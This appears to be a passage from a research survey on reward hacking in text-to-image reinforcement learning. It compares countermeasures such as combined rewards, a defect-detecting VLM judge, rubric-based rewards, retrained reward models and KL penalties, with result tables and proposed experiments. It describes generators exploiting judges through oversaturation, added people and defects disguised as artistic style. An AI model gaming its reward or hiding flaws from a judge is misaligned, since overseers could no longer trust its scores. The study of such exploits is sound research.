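| Judge | Learns from | Output when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Preferences | Score |
| Critique-trained | Preferences and critiques | Score |
| Critique-writing | Preferences and critiques | Critique, then score |

Comparing the first two judges would show the effect of learning from critiques, and comparing the last two would show the effect of writing one before each score. All three should compute the score the same way, for instance as a probability-weighted average of the possible scores. The critique-writing judge will score the same image slightly differently each time, so random noise of the same size should be added to the other two judges' scores. Otherwise a slower decline might only reflect a noisier reward.

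Researchers would then use each judge to train a separate copy of the same generator, with the same algorithm and with prompts selected without using any of the judges. They should continue the runs until at least the generator trained with the plain judge has clearly deteriorated, and repeat each run with several random seeds. They should compare checkpoints both at equal KL divergence from the original generator and after equal numbers of steps.

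Blinded raters would compare images from each checkpoint with images from the untuned generator. The researchers should also measure brightness and saturation and count unrequested people and deformed objects. If writing critiques protects against overoptimization, raters should like the third generator better at its peak than the second, and its ratings should fall less at the same distance from its starting point. If the second and third do equally well and both resist overoptimization longer than the first, the benefit comes from training on critiques. If all three increasingly add unrequested people, the preference data is the more likely cause.

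The human ratings would cost the most. With win rates near one half, estimating the difference between two generators to within 3 percentage points takes about 2,100 independent comparisons for each generator at each checkpoint. Swapping critiques between images costs much less and should come first. If the third judge's scores hardly change when it continues from another image's critique, its critiques can't be restraining the generator, and the long training runs could focus on the first two judges.

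## Do countermeasures stop the exploits, or do generators find new ones?

Some countermeasures change how a single fixed judge computes its reward, by using win rates, a larger reward model or written reasoning. Others add a second judge, spell out the criteria, retrain the judge alongside the generator, or limit how much the generator can change. Most of these countermeasures weaken the exploit they target. It is less clear whether the generator then finds another, because the test runs were mostly short and seldom included a search for new exploits.

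### Combined rewards

Adding a second reward helps most if it penalizes what the first one overrates. Let $\delta_k$ be the average amount by which a feature, such as saturated colour, raises reward $k$, and let $w_k$ be that reward's weight in the sum. The feature changes the combined reward by

$$\Delta=\sum_k w_k\,\delta_k,$$

and training favours it as long as $\Delta$ is positive. If the second reward is indifferent to saturation, its $\delta$ is zero, and $\Delta$ stays positive whatever the weights. The exploit then spreads more slowly, because other differences between the images take up part of the advantage, but it still spreads.

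This fits the results of *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, which trained Janus-Pro on HPSv2 together with the object detector Grounding DINO. Under HPSv2 alone, the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training was steadier with both rewards, and the 7-billion-parameter generator's realism score on WISE, which GPT-4o assigns, rose from 0.547 to 0.570, whereas it fell to 0.475 under HPSv2 alone. But the images were still oversaturated and the objects still deformed. An object detector is unlikely to penalize strong colours, and neither reward reliably penalizes deformed objects.

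Combining HPSv2 with CLIP's measure of prompt fit has given mixed results. FLUX.1-dev gained two points on GenEval in Wang and colleagues' run, though its images were somewhat oversaturated. In Sun and colleagues' run with ordinary DanceGRPO, the model lost twelve points. The runs used different versions of HPSv2 and different training methods, so the outcome evidently depends on more than the choice of rewards.

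Training on two rewards together can also improve one and not the other. *The Image as Its Own Reward* trained Stable Diffusion 3 on PickScore plus a reward for rendering text accurately. Text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.91, as high as with the text reward alone. PickScore fell slightly, from 21.70 to 21.60, whereas training on PickScore alone raised it to 22.82. According to the paper, combining the rewards reduced reward hacking, but their weights were hard to balance.

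### A judge that looks only for defects

Because the existing rewards miss broken objects, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* adds ArtifactReward, its prompted VLM judge, to the training reward. The score comes from the VLM's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts:

$$r=\frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

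The supplement to *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* describes an iterative prompt-tuning process. Each round collected images the VLM had misclassified, rewrote the question based on those errors, and kept the versions that gave the correct labels the highest probability. The example of a tuned question mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and instructs the VLM to disregard deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements.

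ArtifactReward's accuracy of 0.80 on the artifact pairs may be too high, because neither the paper nor its supplement states that the question was tuned on images other than the test images. Choosing the best of many wordings on the test images would inflate the result, even though a question of a few sentences is too short to encode 200 images.

The training runs are better evidence because the judge scores newly generated images in them. The table gives WISE scores without and with ArtifactReward. T2I-R1 is an existing training recipe that combines HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

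| Training reward | 1B: realism | 1B: aesthetics | 7B: realism | 7B: aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPSv2 | 0.452 → 0.576 | 0.612 → 0.547 | 0.475 → 0.661 | 0.653 → 0.582 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 → 0.555 | 0.440 → 0.507 | 0.517 → 0.630 | 0.544 → 0.547 |
| ORM | 0.475 → 0.560 | 0.506 → 0.510 | 0.580 → 0.636 | 0.598 → 0.584 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.481 → 0.577 | 0.596 → 0.521 | 0.570 → 0.647 | 0.676 → 0.588 |
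| T2I-R1 | 0.495 → 0.558 | 0.568 → 0.520 | 0.593 → 0.645 | 0.673 → 0.600 |

Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in all ten comparisons, even when it was added to the four rewards in T2I-R1. Aesthetics fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in the six comparisons that included HPSv2, and rose or barely changed in the other four. This pattern supports the researchers' explanation that ArtifactReward removes some of the exaggerated colour that HPSv2 encourages.

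The measurement is the weak point, because GPT-4o's realism score and ArtifactReward measure almost the same thing and both come from VLMs. A generator that learned to hide defects from one might hide them from the other. The paper reports no human ratings of the tuned generators. On LLM4LLM, whose judges are also fine-tuned VLMs, most gains were small, and the total for the larger generator trained on HPSv2 and Grounding DINO didn't improve (1.0156 without ArtifactReward, 1.0152 with it). EvalAlign, another VLM-based benchmark, shows large gains, but in its table the larger generator has the same scores when trained on Grounding DINO alone as when trained on Grounding DINO plus HPSv2, both with and without ArtifactReward, which looks like a copying error.

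### Explicit criteria

AutoRubric-T2I, the method that Kao and colleagues propose, replaces a learned score with a list of written rules. It starts from 256 human preference pairs, chosen for clear preferences and varied prompts. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred one image and turns the explanations into general rules. Qwen3-VL-8B then gives each image a probability of "yes" for each rule. Let $\Delta s_j^{(i)}$ be the difference between the two images of pair $i$ on rule $j$, and let $z_i$ be 1 or −1 depending on which image people preferred. The weights $w_j$ minimize

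$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j|-\sum_i\log\,\mathrm{sigmoid}\Big(z_i\sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_j^{(i)}\Big).$$

The first term pushes the weights of redundant rules to zero. The method keeps the 20 rules with the largest positive weights, then has Gemini write new rules to cover 16 pairs that those 20 rank wrongly. It repeats this for ten rounds. The reward for an image is the weighted sum of its 20 probabilities.

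Kao and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on this reward and on HPSv3. They also adapted AutoRule, which was developed for text and extracts rules in a similar way but weights them equally. All the rules in the table come from HPSv3's preference data.

| Training reward | UniGenBench++ short: overall / style | UniGenBench++ long: overall / style | TIIF: short / long |
|---|---|---|---|
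| None | 61.0 / 87.6 | 64.0 / 91.7 | 65.3 / 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 / 81.2 | 62.6 / 82.7 | 68.8 / 64.3 |
| AutoRule | 62.1 / 90.2 | 66.3 / 91.4 | 69.1 / 67.2 |
| AutoRubric-T2I | 62.7 / 90.0 | 66.9 / 90.7 | 71.6 / 67.9 |

Both sets of rules avoided the large loss of style seen under HPSv3. On UniGenBench++, equally weighted rules gave most of the improvement over HPSv3 (3.3 of 3.9 points on short prompts and 3.7 of 4.3 on long ones). The learned weights and repeated refinement mattered more on TIIF's short prompts.

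It is less clear that the rules themselves made the difference. The change from HPSv3 also brought in a newer VLM with no preference training, and no run had that VLM score images using a single general question. The rule-based reward was also less accurate than HPSv3 on HPSv3's test pairs (63.9% against 74.0%), another sign that accuracy on fixed pairs poorly predicts how a reward behaves in training.

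A weighted sum still lets a generator make up for failing some rules by doing well on others. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, the grammar score fell from 62.3 to 58.6 under AutoRubric-T2I, though it fell further under HPSv3. Separate rules make such trades visible. HPSv3's picture of the hat, the snowball and the unrequested person scored high on the rules about visual quality and low on those about details of the prompt.

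Xu and colleagues try to prevent such trades altogether. They group VisionReward's yes/no questions into dimensions and use a pair of images for training only if one image scores at least as well as the other on every dimension:

$$R_k(x_i)\ge R_k(x_j)\quad\text{for every dimension }k.$$

They introduced the rule after finding that ordinary preference data, and a generator trained on it, were biased on several finer dimensions. An image that looks better but follows the prompt less well would no longer count as a winner, but a defect that none of the questions detects would still get through. The rule also discards data. If the five image dimensions varied independently and never tied, one image would win on all five in only one pair in 16. In practice the dimensions are probably correlated, so more pairs would qualify.

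The consistency rule hasn't been tested under the kind of training that produced the other exploits. Xu and colleagues use it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on pairs of better and worse images. In standard DPO the pairs are fixed in advance, so the generator can't keep producing new images that the reward overrates. Xu and colleagues leave other training methods to future work. Their video generators had a 31.6% higher win rate when tuned with VisionReward than with VideoScore, an earlier reward model for video, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the consistency rule.

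### Why a fixed judge loses accuracy

A reward model that ranks images well at the start of training can rank them badly later without changing at all. Suppose its score is an image's real quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$. The probability that the higher-scoring of two images is really the better one is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}.$$

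When image quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma_q=1$ and the judge's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma_e=0.5$, the judge is right 85% of the time. As training removes the bad images that the judge recognizes easily, the remaining ones differ less in quality. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.5, accuracy drops to 75% and the share of a high score that is due to error rises from 20% to 50%. If $\sigma_q$ falls to 0.25, accuracy drops to 65% and that share rises to 80%.

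This happens even if the judge's errors stay the same size, but they probably grow as the generator's images become less like those in the judge's training pairs. Training also favours images that the judge scores too high, so the generator tends to produce more of them.

### Reward models that follow the generator

*HPSv3++* extends HPSv3 to address this problem. As a generator was tuned, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores within a group of images fell from 1.07 to 0.82, which the researchers interpret as a loss of ability to tell images apart. They collected about 212,000 new preference pairs, each made up of two images that Qwen-Image, a strong generator, produced for the same prompt. Annotators judged prompt-following and aesthetics separately.

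Training has two stages. In the first, the reward model learns from the new pairs without unlearning the old ones. If the gradient from the new data, $g_{\text{new}}$, conflicts with the gradient from the old data, $g_{\text{ref}}$, the update removes the conflicting part:

$$g=g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{ref}}.$$

In the second stage, the reward model learns to adjust its scores to the generator's capability, which it estimates from the images, and to the training stage, which it receives as a number. Another loss term favors a wider spread of scores within a group.

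The standard deviation of HPSv3++'s scores rises from 1.23 to 2.67 during tuning, but this is weak evidence of better judgement because the loss encourages a wider spread. When the researchers kept the images fixed and changed only the training-stage number, the spread still increased in 98.3% of groups. A wider spread alone leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The adjustment can therefore help only if it changes the order of the images or the relative spacing of their scores, or if the training method normalizes over more than one group, as it did for one of the three generators.

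The new data may also preserve blind spots. The researchers discarded a human label if both HPSv3 and a Qwen3-VL judge disagreed with it. This filtering reduced the text-following pairs from about 145,000 to 95,000 and the aesthetic pairs from 164,000 to 117,000. Many of the discarded labels were probably mistakes. In other cases, people may have noticed something that both models missed, and those labels would have been the most useful for correcting an exploit.

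The researchers tuned three generators with Flow-GRPO for 500 steps and tracked metrics that were not part of the reward. In the table, the number in brackets is the step with the best GenEval score.

| Generator | Reward | GenEval: start / best / step 500 | CLIPScore: start / step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 0.947 / 0.970 (500) / 0.970 | 0.281 / 0.276 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 0.947 / 0.976 (300) / 0.968 | 0.281 / 0.261 |
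| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 0.870 / 0.893 (200) / 0.825 | 0.271 / 0.263 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 0.870 / 0.908 (400) / 0.903 | 0.271 / 0.246 |
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 0.869 / 0.871 (100) / 0.803 | – |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 0.869 / 0.873 (100) / 0.831 | – |

The table omits SDXL's CLIPScore because SDXL's starting values are identical to Qwen-Image's on three of the four metrics, which is hardly possible for two such different generators.

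FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score was clearly better under HPSv3++ than under HPSv3, where it ended below its starting value. But CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, fell further under HPSv3++ for both FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. For Qwen-Image, all four outside metrics declined between steps 300 and 500, which looks like the start of overoptimization, although the paper doesn't report the HPSv3++ score over the same steps. In a human study on Qwen-Image, raters preferred images from the model tuned on HPSv3++ 77.5% of the time. The sample comparisons come from step 300, when three of the four metrics peaked.

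The researchers also say that both HPSv3 and HPSv3++ became more prone to reward hacking with more aggressive training settings, so the metrics could improve while the images did not. They don't describe the exploits or give numbers, but this is a direct report of a generator exploiting a repaired VLM reward model. With more cautious settings, the visible difference between the two reward models shrank.

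*The Image as Its Own Reward* retrains the reward model while the generator is learning. Its method, Adv-GRPO, starts from PickScore and compares the generator's images with reference images that Qwen-Image made for the same prompts. When the generated images score higher on average, Adv-GRPO treats this as a possible sign of hacking and updates the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to reduce

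$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log R(x_{\text{ref}})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1-R(x_{\text{gen}})\right)\right].$$

The reward model thus learns to distinguish generated images from reference images. If the generated images all became darker and the references didn't, the model would start to score dark images lower. This training would not penalize a fault that Qwen-Image shares.

After 1,000 iterations, Adv-GRPO nearly matched Flow-GRPO's PickScore (22.78 against 22.82), and raters clearly preferred its image quality. Compared with the untuned generator's images, though, its images had better aesthetics but somewhat lower quality. They also outscored the reference images throughout training, which the paper treats as a sign of possible hacking. Another possible explanation is that PickScore underrates the reference images, which came from Qwen-Image. The researchers observe that existing reward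 models give many high-quality reference images low scores.

A second version replaces PickScore with a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a vision model trained without human preferences. Raters preferred its images to the untuned generator's on quality, aesthetics and prompt fit. In over 70% of comparisons on quality and aesthetics, they also preferred its images to those from a generator fine-tuned directly on the references, so ordinary imitation doesn't fully explain the gain. Neither version uses a VLM reward model, so it is unknown whether the method would stop the exploits of UnifiedReward or HPSv3.

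### Limits on the generator

The KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place but discourages the generator from moving towards them. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Flow-GRPO with the penalty kept about an eighth of its gain in PickScore and two thirds of its gain in text accuracy, and its images looked worse than Adv-GRPO's. The paper concludes that a large coefficient restricts learning and a small one doesn't prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues had found that a well-chosen coefficient could preserve both reward and quality, so the result depends heavily on tuning. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium also learned to add people when trained with HPSv3 as the reward, despite a penalty.

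The penalty is a poor defence against exploits that the generator already produces often. Raising the share of images with some feature from $\epsilon$ to $s$ requires a KL divergence of at least

$$s\ln\frac{s}{\epsilon}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Raising a feature's frequency from 0.1% of images to 90% requires a KL divergence from the original generator of at least 5.9 nats, while raising it from 30% to 90% can require as little as 0.8. A KL penalty strict enough to block strange, rare images may therefore still allow more people, brighter colours or plainer backgrounds.

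Early stopping avoids the worst images if developers can tell when to stop. When FLUX.1-dev was trained on HPSv3 in the *HPSv3++* experiments, CLIPScore and GenEval, which measure prompt following, peaked at steps 100 and 200, while HPSv2 and the aesthetic score were still rising at step 500. A developer who watched only the last two would have kept training while prompt following got worse.

Smoothing is an option when training uses the reward model's gradients. Instead of the gradient at one image, the generator follows the average gradient over many slightly noisy copies of it, which is the gradient of

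$$R_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[R(x+\varepsilon)\right].$$

Smoothing the reward gradient with noise weakens any gain in score that disappears when the pixels change a little, as many adversarial patterns do, but not a gain that survives the noise. If the score rises steadily with brightness, for example, averaging leaves the gradient unchanged. Smoothing might therefore reduce the fine texture seen with HPSv3's gradients, but probably not the oversaturation. The experiments with ArtifactReward, AutoRubric-T2I, HPSv3++ and Adv-GRPO can't confirm this, because none of them used reward gradients for training.

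### Looking for exploits of the repaired reward

Apart from the brief statement about HPSv3++, none of these papers reports deliberately testing how its own remedy fails under longer or stronger training. The evidence for ArtifactReward is mainly sample images and benchmark scores. Because ArtifactReward is instructed to disregard deliberate artistic styles, a generator could reduce its penalties by making deformed objects look like part of a painting or a surreal scene, rather than by deforming fewer of them. Counting stylized images for prompts that ask for photographs would show whether this happens.

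Kao and colleagues ended their AutoRubric-T2I runs at 500 steps. The exploit of HPSv3 was visible by then, so the comparison between the two rewards is fair, but the rules might fail later. Exploits of the diffusion-based DiNa-LRM, for example, appeared only in its longer run. Longer runs with AutoRubric-T2I would take a lot of compute, since a 500-step run already requires about 11.5 million VLM judgements (20 rules for each of 576,000 images).

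A search for new exploits shouldn't rely only on metrics for known ones, which may miss them. Raters could compare images generated from the same prompts early and late in training and describe in their own words what has changed. If many raters independently mention the same unrequested change, researchers can test whether the repaired reward model favours it.
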